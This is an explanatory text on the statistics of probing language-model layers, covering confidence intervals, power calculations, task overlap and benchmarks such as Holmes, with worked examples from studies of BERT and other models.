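A correlation shows how closely the measured depths follow the predicted order, and an interval around it shows how much a different sample of tasks might have changed it. The usual approximation converts the correlation *r* to a scale on which its error is nearly normal:

atanh(*r*) ± 1.96 / √(*k* − 3), where atanh(*r*) = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*))

The researcher then converts both ends of the interval back to the original scale. The formula assumes that the tasks are independent and that their depths are roughly normally distributed, so with eight tasks the interval is only a guide. With three tasks, the formula divides by zero and gives no interval.

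Fisher's transformation gives a 95% confidence interval for each of the two correlations that Niu and colleagues calculated for the eight edge-probing tasks. For the centre of gravity, *r* is 0.319, so the interval on the transformed scale is 0.331 ± 0.877, which converts back to −0.50 to 0.84. For the expected layer, *r* is 0.933 and the interval runs from 0.67 to 0.99.

The weaker correlation, with a p-value of 0.44, neither supports nor refutes the classical order. Given the interval, the centre of gravity may follow that order closely, not at all, or even somewhat in reverse, so the high p-value is not evidence against the order. The stronger correlation is very unlikely to be due to sampling chance if the eight tasks are independent, but depth may not be the reason for it.

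The same caution applies to the argument against the pipeline. Niu and colleagues point out that the classical order correlates more strongly with how evenly the gains are spread (−0.869) than with how consistently they shrink from layer to layer (−0.793). With only eight tasks, the confidence intervals run from −0.98 to −0.42 and from −0.96 to −0.20, too wide to support a conclusion from such a small difference.

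The interval narrows slowly as tasks are added. The table shows what a study could conclude from an observed correlation of 0.5.

| Tasks | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 4 | −0.89 to 0.99 |
| 8 | −0.32 to 0.89 |
| 17 | 0.03 to 0.79 |
| 30 | 0.17 to 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 |

For a claim about two levels, the gap in layers is easier to interpret than a correlation. In Jawahar and colleagues' results, the semantic tasks peak 1.3 layers later than the syntactic ones on average, and peaks within a level have a standard deviation of 2.1 layers. With three syntactic and five semantic tasks, the 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from −2.4 to 5.0 layers, so semantics could come before or after syntax.

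### Power

Before running any probes, a researcher can calculate how many tasks would probably reveal an order that really exists. Statistical power is the probability of getting a significant result when the effect is real, and 80 per cent is a common target. For a true correlation *ρ* and a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the approximate number of tasks is:

*k* = ((1.96 + 0.84) / atanh(*ρ*))² + 3

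The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power, and their sum is 2.80. If *ρ* is 0.5, atanh(*ρ*) is 0.549, and 2.80/0.549 is 5.10. Squaring this and adding 3 gives about 29 tasks. The formula makes the same assumptions as the interval.

| True correlation | Tasks needed, two-sided test | Tasks needed, one-sided test | Power with eight tasks, two-sided test (%) |
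|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 6 | 91 |
| 0.7 | 14 | 12 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 24 | 23 |
| 0.3 | 85 | 68 | 11 |

A one-sided test counts only evidence in the predicted direction, so it needs fewer tasks. It is legitimate if the researcher wrote down the direction beforehand and would treat a reversed order as a failed prediction, however large the reversal.

Eight tasks are therefore enough only if depth follows the predicted order almost perfectly. If the relationship is weaker, significant results tend to exaggerate it. With eight tasks, an observed correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be significant, so if the true correlation is 0.5, every significant result in the predicted direction overstates it by at least 0.2.

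For two levels, the researcher can work directly in layers. If *s* is the standard deviation of depths within a level and *g* is the smallest gap worth detecting, each level needs roughly this many tasks:

*n* = 2 × (2.8 × *s*/*g*)² + 1

With a standard deviation of two layers, detecting a gap of two layers requires about 17 tasks per level, and detecting a gap of one layer requires about 64. If the gap of 1.3 layers and the standard deviation of 2.1 in Jawahar and colleagues' results were the true values, a study would need about 43 tasks per level.

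The calculation requires an estimate of *s*, and small pilot studies give imprecise ones. With eight tasks across two levels, the 95 per cent interval around an estimate of 2.1 layers runs from 1.3 to 4.6. A gap of two layers would then require anywhere from 8 to 83 tasks per level. It is safer to plan for a value of *s* in the upper part of the interval, or to add tasks in stages with a stopping rule written down in advance.

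Matching tasks in pairs can reduce the number needed. Suppose a researcher pairs each syntactic task with a semantic one that uses the same sentences, probe and input. If the depths within a pair are correlated at 0.5, the difference between them has a standard deviation of two layers, the same as for the depths themselves. Detecting a gap of two layers then takes about ten pairs, or 20 tasks instead of 34. Closer matching would reduce the number further.

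### Overlapping tasks

The calculations so far assume that every task provides new evidence. Tasks that share a text collection, an annotation scheme or a shortcut will tend to have similar depths for reasons unrelated to their level. If the depths of *k* tasks have an average correlation of *r* with each other, the mean depth is only as precise as one from this many independent tasks:

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

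Here *r* describes how alike the tasks are, not how well they follow an order. Every task counts in full when *r* is 0, but all the tasks together count as one when *r* is 1. The formula assumes that the depths vary equally from task to task and that the researcher weights the tasks equally in the mean.

| Tasks | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
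| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Upper limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

Ten tasks with an average correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones. Adding more tasks with the same average correlation can't raise that number above 2, or above 1/*r* for an average correlation of *r*. The only way to exceed this limit is to replace some of the tasks with less similar ones.

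Eleven of the seventeen tasks in Liu and colleagues' suite use text from the Penn Treebank. If *r* were 0.5 for those eleven, they would provide as much information as 1.8 independent tasks, which is less than three tasks from three unrelated collections would provide. The true value of *r* is unknown and hard to estimate from a small suite, but a researcher can repeat the power calculation with several plausible values. The number of tasks needed to detect a gap of two layers rises from 17 per level to 108 per level if tasks at the same level have an average correlation of only 0.05 and tasks at different levels have none, and no number of tasks is enough if the same-level correlation is 0.1.

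Generating hundreds of tasks automatically would not avoid the problem. *Quantifying Adaptability in Pre-trained Language Models with 500 Tasks* (2021) criticises GLUE and SuperGLUE, two older benchmarks that each combine about ten language tasks, for having too few distinct tasks to show which features of a task help a model adapt to it. It uses procedurally generated data instead, prioritising coverage over naturalness. Generated tasks can vary one feature at a time, which helps explain a result. But if 500 probing tasks had an average correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to only 9.8 independent ones.

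Overlap does less damage when both levels share it equally, because it then leaves the gap between them unchanged. Matched pairs rely on this.

### Why seeds, sentences and models do not replace tasks

Repeating a task many times measures that task's depth precisely, but it adds no information about other tasks. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, a tutorial for psychologists, makes the same distinction between repeated measurements of one experience and measurements with different stimuli. Researchers want to generalise to stimuli they could have presented but did not, whereas they expect no real differences among repeats and don't want to generalise to further repeats.

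Suppose the depths of tasks at one level have a standard deviation of two layers, and runs of the same task with different random seeds have a standard deviation of one layer. With *k* tasks and *s* runs per task, the standard error of the level's mean depth is √(4/*k* + 1/(*k* × *s*)).

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error (layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 1.01 |
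| 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 0.35 |

With 40 runs in total, running 40 tasks once each gives an error about a third as large as running four tasks ten times each. With only four tasks, the error can't fall below one layer, however many runs each task gets. A few runs per task are still worthwhile, because they show whether a task's depth is stable enough to use.

A large number of data points can be misleading. Niu and colleagues used GridLoc to collect 600 per task, or 4,800 across the eight syntactic and semantic tasks, and the rank correlation with the claimed order was 0.134. If the points were independent, this correlation would be about 14 standard errors above zero, which would look like overwhelming evidence of a weak order. But the relevant count for a claim about levels is the number of tasks, and with eight independent tasks the correlation is less than half a standard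 error above zero. Both figures ignore ties.

Extra sentences have the same limitation as extra seeds, although they help to locate the peak of a nearly flat curve.

Models differ from seeds and sentences because researchers often want to generalise to other models, but a new model doesn't count as a new task. Suppose three syntactic tasks come before three semantic ones in each of 25 models. All the models share the same six datasets, so the probability that the choice of tasks produced this result can still be 1/20, and it would be wrong to raise that to the 25th power.

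Brain-imaging studies can also exaggerate effects by using too few stimuli, even when they have many participants. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* re-analysed experiments with fairly large groups of participants and found much smaller standardised effects once the analysis allowed for variation between stimuli. It attributes this mainly to the small sets of stimuli. It argues that most researchers would distrust a comparison of five highly variable people with five others, yet many routinely compare sets of stimuli that are just as small. The exaggeration shrinks predictably as the number of stimuli increases.

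A mixed model, the kind of analysis that Yarkoni discusses, can handle tasks and models together. In its simplest form, the depth of task *i* in model *j* is:

*d*ᵢⱼ = *a* + *b* × levelᵢ + *u*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here levelᵢ is 0 for a syntactic task and 1 for a semantic one, so *b* is the gap between the levels. The random effects *u*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ describe how far task *i* and model *j* depart from the average, and *e*ᵢⱼ is the remaining variation. Adding models reduces the uncertainty from *v*ⱼ and *e*ᵢⱼ, but only adding tasks reduces the uncertainty from *u*ᵢ. Leaving *u*ᵢ out makes the interval for *b* much too narrow. If the gap differs between models, the researcher should also let *b* vary by model.

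### When a few well-chosen tasks are enough

Many researchers choose tasks because a theory makes a prediction about them, so they would reject the idea that their tasks are a sample. A random draw from all available datasets would produce a worse study. For example, adding 30 unrelated syntactic tasks to Blevins and colleagues' graded series would not have made it a better test of whether height in the grammatical tree matters.

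Psychologists have had this argument about words for decades. *A further look at "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (2003) found a good deal of confusion about how to analyse experiments that use words, even though the literature had already covered the main issues extensively. Those who defend treating words as fixed point out that experimenters seldom pick them at random. Experimenters match the words in each condition for properties such as length and frequency, which removes much of the variation that random sampling would bring. Treating words as a sample can also lead researchers to miss real differences. In Forster and Dickinson's simulations, the tests that allow for variation among both people and words were very conservative when the words differed little in their effects.

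There are good reasons to use few tasks for some claims. To check whether a task is part of a sample, a researcher can imagine replacing it with another from the same level. If the wording of the claim would stay the same, the task represents others at that level. For example, "Syntax becomes readable before semantics" would stay the same if an agreement task replaced a dependency task. "A word's parent phrase becomes readable before its grandparent phrase" would have to change if either task were replaced, because it names both.

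By this test, claims about one property or a matched pair can rely on tasks chosen for theoretical reasons, while claims about levels need a sample. Claims about small, closed classes fall in between. If a class has ten members and the study covers eight, the claim has to generalise to only two more, and the standard error is multiplied by about √(1 − 8/10), or 0.45. If the study covers all ten, the choice of members adds no sampling error, though a different dataset for the same property could still give a different depth.

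A few tasks can also refute a universal claim, even though they could never establish it. A single valid counterexample refutes the claim that every syntactic property becomes readable before every semantic one. In Jawahar and colleagues' results, subject number peaks at layer 6 and bigram shift at layer 9. If subject number is semantic and both tasks measure what their names suggest, that pair is such a counterexample. It is almost no evidence against the weaker claim that syntax comes first on average.

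Researchers who rely on well-chosen tasks must themselves decide which tasks are well chosen. *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets*, which concerns experiments on recognising spoken words, discusses item selection in relation to "researcher degrees of freedom", the flexible decisions that can make even an impossible result statistically significant. Careful matching does not remove this freedom, because there are usually several defensible ways to match. A theory protects against this problem only if it determines the tasks and their predicted order before anyone has seen a layer curve. The general idea that language models process grammar before meaning determines neither, because it is compatible with almost any choice of syntactic and semantic tasks.

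## Reporting many tasks without losing the explanation

Few probing studies have used nearly as many tasks as these calculations require. In *Holmes*, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (2024) searched about 28,000 papers from 2015 to August 2023 and identified 274 studies that probed language models for linguistic phenomena. Together, these studies covered 289 tasks and 161 models but left most combinations of task and model untested. They ran 72 per cent of the tasks on BERT and 42 per cent on RoBERTa, but more than 20 per cent on only one other model. Part-of-speech tagging was the only task run on more than 20 per cent of the models. Even the standard checks have been tried on few tasks, since the studies that dealt with probing methods, such as control tasks, used only 36 between them.

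Each of these studies has its own probes, data and scores, so pooling them does not produce one broad study. Graichen and colleagues had the same difficulty with their 3,000 results on syntax. A researcher who wants breadth has to run many tasks in the same way, then present perhaps a hundred layer curves so that readers can still see why the curves differ.

### A benchmark of 208 datasets that reads one layer

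Waldis and colleagues built a benchmark of 208 English datasets. These cover 66 phenomena, about three datasets for each, so the benchmark's breadth is closer to 66 than to 208. The phenomena fall into five types: morphology (the structure of words), syntax, semantics, reasoning (which includes negation) and discourse. For each of 59 models, they trained a linear probe on every dataset with five random seeds. They reported these main results:

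- Probes did better on morphology and syntax than on the other three types. Waldis and colleagues suggest that morphology and syntax depend more on neighbouring words.
- No model was best on all five types.
- Among models with up to 220 million parameters, those that read context on both sides of a word won 52 per cent of their comparisons with other models. Those that read only the words to the left won 21 per cent.
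- Larger models did better within two families, Pythia and T5. Morphology and syntax improved sharply once the models passed 0.5 billion parameters in Pythia and 1 billion in T5.
- Training models to follow instructions raised their winning rate on morphology by an average of 10 per cent and lowered it on semantics by 3 per cent. For individual models, the change on morphology ranged from −8 to +41 per cent.

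The first result needs some care to interpret because the datasets differ in difficulty. Datasets with many possible labels scored around 0.3, while those with two labels scored between 0.6 and 0.9. The average for each type therefore depends partly on how many of its datasets have only two labels.

The probes read only the last layer of each model, a limitation that Waldis and colleagues acknowledge. The results therefore cannot show at which layer syntax or semantics becomes readable, even though they cover 200 datasets. Using only the last layer may also put some models at a disadvantage. If models that predict the next word specialise their top layers for that purpose, part of their deficit might disappear at a middle layer.

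Other researchers can adapt the datasets and code to probe any layer, but this takes considerable compute. For a model with 70 billion parameters, encoding the text takes about six GPU days, and training the 208 probes for one layer takes two more. Probing 80 layers would hardly change the encoding time, because one pass through the model produces the vectors for every layer, but training the probes would take about 160 GPU days.

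A reduced version, FlashHolmes, needs about 3 per cent of the computation. It leaves out 18 datasets that require a licence and uses 1/32 of the training examples. A model's rank usually changes by no more than one or two places. Layer rankings may not be as stable, because the number of training examples can change which layer scores best. Anyone using FlashHolmes for layer curves should first compare it with the full version on a few tasks.

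### Sixty-eight features at every layer of BERT

*Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model* (Miaschi, Brunato and colleagues, 2020) compared BERT-base's 12 layers on 68 numerical features of a sentence, such as the depth of its grammatical tree or the share of its words that are nouns. Linear probes predicted these features from the start marker's vector at each layer. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true values over 23,943 sentences.

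Many of these features vary with sentence length, so Miaschi and colleagues used the correlation between each feature and length as a baseline. The table shows the nine groups they had sorted the features into beforehand, with BERT's scores averaged over the layers.

| Group | Example of a feature | BERT | Length alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | Average word length | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
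| Vocabulary | Share of distinct words | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Parts of speech | Share of nouns | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Verb inflection | Share of past-tense verbs | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Verb structure | Average number of dependents per verb | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Tree shape | Depth of the tree | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Word order | Subject before the verb | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Grammatical relations | Share of each type of link | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
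| Subordination | Share of subordinate clauses | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

Vocabulary and tree shape both score 0.78, but sentence length alone gives 0.70 for tree shape and only 0.23 for vocabulary. A layer curve for tree shape could therefore mostly reflect sentence length.

Raw-text and part-of-speech information declined within the first three layers, while information about word order, subordination and verb structure rose in the middle layers. This roughly fits the idea that simpler properties come first. But the suite has no semantic group, so even its 68 tasks cannot test whether syntax precedes semantics.

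Features in the same group often behaved differently. Word length, for example, scored well below sentence length at every layer, although both are raw-text features. Miaschi and colleagues then clustered the 68 features by their scores across the layers, without using the groups. The resulting clusters mixed features from different groups. One contained sentence length, tree depth and the share of determiners. They conclude that the order in which BERT stores the features does not necessarily follow the traditional levels of annotation.

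The clustering is weaker evidence about order than it may seem, because it used the distance between raw scores, which depends on the height of a curve as well as its shape. Suppose three features have these scores at an early, a middle and a late layer:

| Feature | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

A and B decline in exactly the same way, but the distance between them is 0.69. The distance between A and C is only 0.14, so the method would group A with C, even though A falls and C rises. A researcher interested in order should first give all the curves the same average and spread.

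### Why the best layer for an applied task is hard to explain

Some of the widest comparisons of layers use applied tasks instead of linguistic ones. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which measures how useful the vectors of whole texts are. The tasks include classifying texts, grouping similar ones and ranking search results. The models included BERT, Pythia, Llama 3 and Mamba, which is not a transformer. On nearly every task, an intermediate layer beat the last one, and the average gain was between 2 and 16 points.

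This result is useful to someone who needs good text vectors, but part of it would occur by chance. If a model had 24 equally good layers whose scores varied randomly, the last layer would be best on only one task in 24. The size of the gain is therefore better evidence than the number of tasks with a gain, and gains near 16 points are unlikely to be noise. Researchers can avoid the problem by using some of the tasks to choose the layer and the rest to measure the gain.

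Skean and colleagues suggest that middle layers balance keeping useful information against discarding noise. In Pythia-410M, task performance was closely associated with several general measures of the vectors, such as how much they change when the input has typing errors. But these associations do not show which information makes a middle layer good at sorting search results.

An applied task usually depends on several properties. Suppose a probe sorts messages to a bank by the customer's reason for writing. It can classify some from one word, such as "mortgage", but others, such as "I never asked for this to be sent to my old address", require context. The table shows invented results for 100 messages.

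| Layer | Solved by recognising a word | Solved only with context | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| 2 | 38 | 15 | 53 |
| 3 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
| 4 | 22 | 32 | 54 |
| 5 | 10 | 36 | 46 |

The task peaks at layer 3, although word identity is easiest to read at layer 1 and context at layer 5. An engineer should use layer 3, but a researcher who concluded that the model understands customers' intentions there would be describing the dataset's mix of messages. If more of the messages depended on word identity, the task would peak earlier.

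The type of model also affects the result. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports separate curves for classification, retrieval and reranking from the same benchmark, which fall into a few typical shapes. In models trained specifically to produce text vectors, scores stay level or rise slowly through the middle layers and then rise sharply, typically peaking in the last few layers, though not always the very last. Word-level features were hardest to recover in the middle layers, but the applied tasks showed no compensating improvement there.

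#### Different points within one layer

A single layer, such as "layer 12", has several places to put a probe. Each layer of a current language model normalises the vectors, which rescales them, then passes them through self-attention, normalises them again and passes them through a further network. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, probed eight points in every layer. Their experiments on text used nine language models and 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. Experiments on image models brought the total to more than 144,000 probe evaluations.

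The table gives the average accuracy for the largest model in each of the three families of language models.

| Where the probe reads | Qwen3 8B (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) | Gemma 3 12B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the last layer | 57.6 | 59.9 | 61.5 |
| Output of the layer at 60% depth | 58.3 | 61.3 | 62.6 |
| Second normalisation step at 60% depth | 61.1 | 62.3 | 64.2 |
| Best point in the whole model | 61.6 | 62.8 | 64.3 |

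In Qwen3 8B, moving the probe from the last layer to 60 per cent depth raises accuracy by 0.7 points, and moving it to a different point within that layer adds another 2.8. Normalisation rescales a vector without drawing on other words, so the higher accuracy probably means the information is easier to extract there, not that there is more of it.

Reading from the second normalisation step at 60 per cent depth beat the usual choice by 2.44 points on average over the nine models. That figure is slightly inflated, because Odonnat and colleagues chose the depth after seeing results for the same models and tasks. Reading from this point also did not help in 48 of the 216 combinations of model and task, which the average does not show.

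Odonnat and colleagues wanted to find useful vectors, not to explain how the models compute, but they found that the best depth depends on the point within the layer. A study that compares the depth of two properties should therefore use the same point for both and name it in the report.

### How an average can conceal every curve

Suppose a suite has ten tasks, each probed at an early, a middle and a late layer. Five tasks score 90, 80 and 70 at those layers, and the other five score 70, 80 and 90. The average is 80 at every layer, so a reader who saw only the average would conclude that depth makes no difference, even though every task's score changes by 20 points between the early and late layers.

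The proportion of each kind of task can also create a peak. If seven tasks decline across the layers and three rise, the average falls from 84 to 80 to 76, so the early layer looks best. Reversing the proportions makes the late layer look best, even though the model is the same. The "best layer overall" therefore means little unless the researcher can justify the mix of tasks.

Tasks with large changes also dominate the average. If one task rises by 40 points with depth and four others each fall by 5, the average rises by 4 points, even though performance falls on four of the five. Ranking the layers within each task and averaging the ranks would avoid this problem, but it would give random differences on a flat curve as much influence as large differences on a steep one.

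Reporting the spread between tasks at each layer is an easy partial remedy. In the example with five tasks of each kind, the standard deviation is 10 points at the early layer, 0 at the middle layer and 10 at the late layer. This shows that scores differ between tasks at the early and late layers, but not which tasks rise and which fall, so readers still need the separate curves.

### What close study of one property can add

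*Derivational Probing* shows what a researcher can learn by breaking a single property into parts. It examines how BERT builds up the grammatical structure of a sentence. In "The old guards opened the heavy gate", some links hold a phrase together, such as "old" to "guards" and "heavy" to "gate". Others connect the main verb to its dependents, such as "opened" to "guards" and "gate". The model might form the small phrases first, the main clause first, or both at the same time.

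The method adapts an earlier probe that represents grammatical links as distances:

1. Train a matrix *B* so that the distance between two transformed vectors, ‖*B*hᵢ − *B*hⱼ‖, matches the number of links between the two words in the correct tree.
2. For a new sentence, connect all the words into the tree with the smallest total distance.
3. Calculate the share of correct links, separately for the small phrases and the main clause.
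4. Repeat this with cumulative probes, as in the pipeline study, and calculate the expected layer for each kind of link.

The data were 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia. Their main clauses followed four common patterns, and an automatic parser assigned the links. In all four patterns, the links of the main clause had a later expected layer than those of the small phrases in BERT-base and BERT-large, so the main clause formed last. In GPT-2, the expected layers were close together, which suggests that both kinds of structure form in parallel.

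A single accuracy curve for the whole tree would not show this, because in BERT that curve rises and then levels off around the middle layers. Both scores come from the same probe and sentences, and the study compares three possible orders, so the result explains more than another peak labelled "syntax" would.

Close study does not rule out every rival explanation, however. In the sentence about the guards, linked words are on average 1.5 places apart within the phrases and 2 places apart in the main clause, so distance might account for some of the delay. *Derivational Probing* also acknowledges that meaning may influence its syntactic probe, and suggests testing the probe on nonsense sentences.

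The second experiment compared this timing with the model's mistakes. BERT had to give a higher probability to "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" than to the same sentence with "avoids". Both versions of BERT were right on about 98 per cent of 1,000 such pairs. BERT-base tended to form the main clause earlier when it failed than when it succeeded, whereas BERT-large tended to form it later when it failed.

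The paper suggests that there is an optimal time to form the main clause, and that forming it too early or too late causes errors. But the comparison is based on 16 failures in BERT-base and 17 in BERT-large, and the error bars show variation between five random seeds, not between sentences. Since errors in either direction would fit an optimum, the claim needs a test on new sentences with the range of good layers fixed beforehand.

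*Derivational Probing* covers one property in simple English sentences, so it cannot show that syntax precedes semantics. It is useful for a study of many tasks because it distinguishes small phrases from main clauses, which a score for the whole tree does not.

### Keeping the tasks visible in a wide study

Researchers who use many tasks usually need to report group averages, because readers cannot compare a hundred curves by eye. They should keep the groups they fixed in advance, even if results differ between tasks within a group. Miaschi and colleagues could discover that their features did not cluster by level of annotation only because they had groups to compare the clusters with. If they had regrouped the features to match the results, the groups would have looked tidy only because they had been chosen to fit.

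The rule for assigning tasks to categories also has to be the same throughout. Waldis and colleagues kept the original studies' classifications where there were any. Tense is therefore semantic in their benchmark, as it was in the ten-task suite, although they acknowledge that it could count as syntax. This policy is easy to check, but it mixes the different rules of many research groups in one list.

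A group's average also depends on whether it is taken over datasets or phenomena. Suppose a group contains three phenomena. One has eight datasets, all with an expected layer of 3, and the other two have one dataset each, with an expected layer of 9. Averaging over the ten datasets gives 4.2, while averaging over the three phenomena gives 7. Averaging over phenomena is usually better for a claim about a level, because the number of datasets mostly reflects what other researchers happened to annotate.

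#### Leaving out one task at a time

Each group average should appear beside the results for its individual tasks, with their baselines and the variation between seeds. Readers can then see whether the average describes most of the group or depends on one unusual task. A researcher can show this directly by recalculating the average, leaving out one task at a time. The table does this for the best layers that Jawahar and colleagues published for the syntactic and semantic tasks in the ten-task suite.

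| Task left out | Syntactic average | Semantic average | Gap in layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 8.6 | 1.3 |
| Tree depth | 8.0 | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Top constituents | 7.5 | 8.6 | 1.1 |
| Bigram shift | 6.5 | 8.6 | 2.1 |
| Subject number | 7.3 | 9.3 | 1.9 |
| Object number | 7.3 | 9.0 | 1.7 |
| Tense | 7.3 | 8.5 | 1.2 |
| Coordination inversion | 7.3 | 8.5 | 1.2 |
| Semantic odd man out | 7.3 | 7.8 | 0.4 |

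Semantics still comes later whichever task is left out, but the gap varies from 0.4 to 2.1 layers. Leaving out one task is a mild test, because a completely different set of tasks could change the gap much more. The table therefore can't replace the confidence interval for the gap, but it does identify the most influential task, which the researcher can then examine for shortcuts.

Tasks that share a source should also be removed as a group, because removing just one barely changes the result if the others have the same flaw. In the edge-probing suite, removing every OntoNotes dataset would leave dependencies, proto-roles, relations and the hard pronouns. Only one of these tasks is syntactic, so the suite could no longer support a claim about levels. Removing tasks one at a time would not reveal this weakness.

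#### Modelling many properties together

Separate probes have another limitation, which is that their scores are hard to compare and may reflect the same information. A part-of-speech probe and a word-identity probe can both succeed because the vector identifies the word. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, deal with this by reversing the direction of the probe. Their encoding probe receives a set of linguistic features and tries to reconstruct the model's vector. They measure its error as unexplained variance, the share of the variation in the vectors that the features fail to predict:

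*U* = *SS*_res / *SS*_tot

*SS*_res is the sum of the squared errors and *SS*_tot is the total variation. To find the contribution of one set of features, such as syntax, they train the probe again without it and calculate the increase in error:

contribution(syntax) = *U*(all features except syntax) − *U*(all features)

Suppose the unexplained variance at some layer is 0.55 with all the features, 0.58 without syntax, 0.70 without word features and 0.85 without either. Removing both sets raises the unexplained variance by 0.30. Of that, 0.03 is information only syntax can supply, 0.15 is information only word features can supply, and the remaining 0.12 is information either set can supply. With two ordinary probes, one for each set, this shared information would raise both scores.

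Shen and colleagues applied this method to BERT-base, using about 180,000 tokens of audiobook text. Their syntactic features included part of speech, the type of grammatical link and the word's depth in the tree, and their lexical features were static word vectors. Removing either set of features increased the error, but removing the lexical features increased it more. They conclude that the readability of syntax does not come entirely from its correlation with words.

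Experiments on speech models show why a high probe score can be misleading. In one model, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and speech sounds with 70.3 per cent. Yet speech sounds contributed more than speaker identity to reconstructing the vectors. The two tasks had different baselines and levels of difficulty, so comparing their accuracies could not show which information shaped the vectors more.

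The encoding probe's results depend heavily on the features the researcher supplies. In this study, the syntactic set also contained the word's position and the number of words in the sentence, which many researchers would call surface features, so part of the contribution of "syntax" may come from them. Static word vectors are also an imperfect stand-in for word identity, so the syntactic features may receive credit for facts about particular words that the lexical features missed. Shen and colleagues warn that a set of features can appear more important just because it is larger or richer.

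Some newer models have one dominant direction in their middle layers. Unless a researcher first rescales the vector's values, the encoding probe might mainly explain that direction and miss properties that an ordinary probe can easily detect.

A study of order could calculate each property's separate contribution at every layer and plot the results side by side. This requires the same sentences to be labeled for every property, which most suites don't offer. OntoNotes provides labels for parts of speech, constituents, entities, semantic roles and coreference, so a joint model could include five of the eight edge-probing tasks. This would control for overlap between those properties, but the results would depend on a single collection of texts, so the researcher should repeat at least the ordinary probes on others.

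## Testing whether the model uses what the probes find

Even a perfect order on forty valid tasks would still not settle the processing claim, the strongest of the five kinds, because a probe and the model's next layer may use different parts of the same vector.

Suppose a layer represents each word as a vector of two numbers. The first is 1 for nouns and −1 for other words, and the second encodes something else. If the next layer multiplies the first number by 0 and the second by 3, a probe on the vector can identify nouns perfectly, but changing the first number would have no effect on the output. Probes could find forty properties in the same way without the model using any of them.

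Researchers still often describe the order in which probes find information across layers as the order in which the model processes it. For example, *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* describes an emerging consensus, based on probing studies, that the deep layers of language models perform syntactic analysis and then semantic processing.

### Properties that the training task did not need

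Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode properties that are useless for their training task. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one dataset, they kept only the 69,652 of the 392,702 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose an answer. They made similar datasets with only singular subjects (102,452 pairs) and only singular objects (43,178 pairs).

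For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples of the full dataset, where the property varied. They then probed the sentence vectors with the tense and number tasks from the ten-task suite. The table shows the results for a recurrent network that averages its vectors over the sentence. Guessing scores 50 per cent.

| Property | Probe accuracy when the property varied in training (%) | Probe accuracy when it was constant (%) |
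|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Across all four types of sentence vector they tried, holding a property constant never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.6 points.

Much of this information came from the GloVe word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the averaging network on the full dataset starting from random word vectors, its tense score fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. But networks that started from random vectors encoded tense about equally well whether or not tense varied in the training data.

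In a further experiment, a network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b". The researchers inserted a "c" at random into half the strings as noise. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less accurately in networks with smaller vectors.

These experiments used recurrent networks and simple sums of word vectors, not transformers, and did not compare layers. Grammar is also more useful for BERT's training task, since filling the gap in "the old guards ___ the gate" requires a verb. The results therefore show that a probe can find a property the model does not use, but they do not show that this is true of syntax in BERT. Testing whether BERT uses syntax requires changing its vectors.

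### Removing a property from BERT

*Amnesic Probing*, by Elazar, Ravfogel, Jacovi and Goldberg, removes a property from the vectors and measures how much worse BERT becomes at predicting words. For parts of speech, the procedure is:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the tags from BERT's top-layer vectors. The probe's weights define the directions in which vectors for different tags differ.
2. Project those directions out. For a direction *w* of length 1, each vector *h* becomes *h*′ = *h* − (*w* · *h*)*w*. If *w* is (0.6, 0.8) and *h* is (5, 5), then *w* · *h* is 7 and *h*′ is (0.8, −0.6). The product *w* · *h*′ is 0, so the probe finds nothing in that direction any more.
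3. Train a new probe on the altered vectors and remove its directions too. Repeat until a probe does no more than one point better than always guessing the most common tag.
4. Give the altered vectors to the part of BERT that predicts words, and measure its accuracy.
5. Repeat with the same number of random directions. Any large change to the vectors may harm predictions, so the property counts as used only if removing it does more damage than this.
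6. Add the correct tags back as extra input and retrain the prediction step. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the tags is enough to explain the damage.

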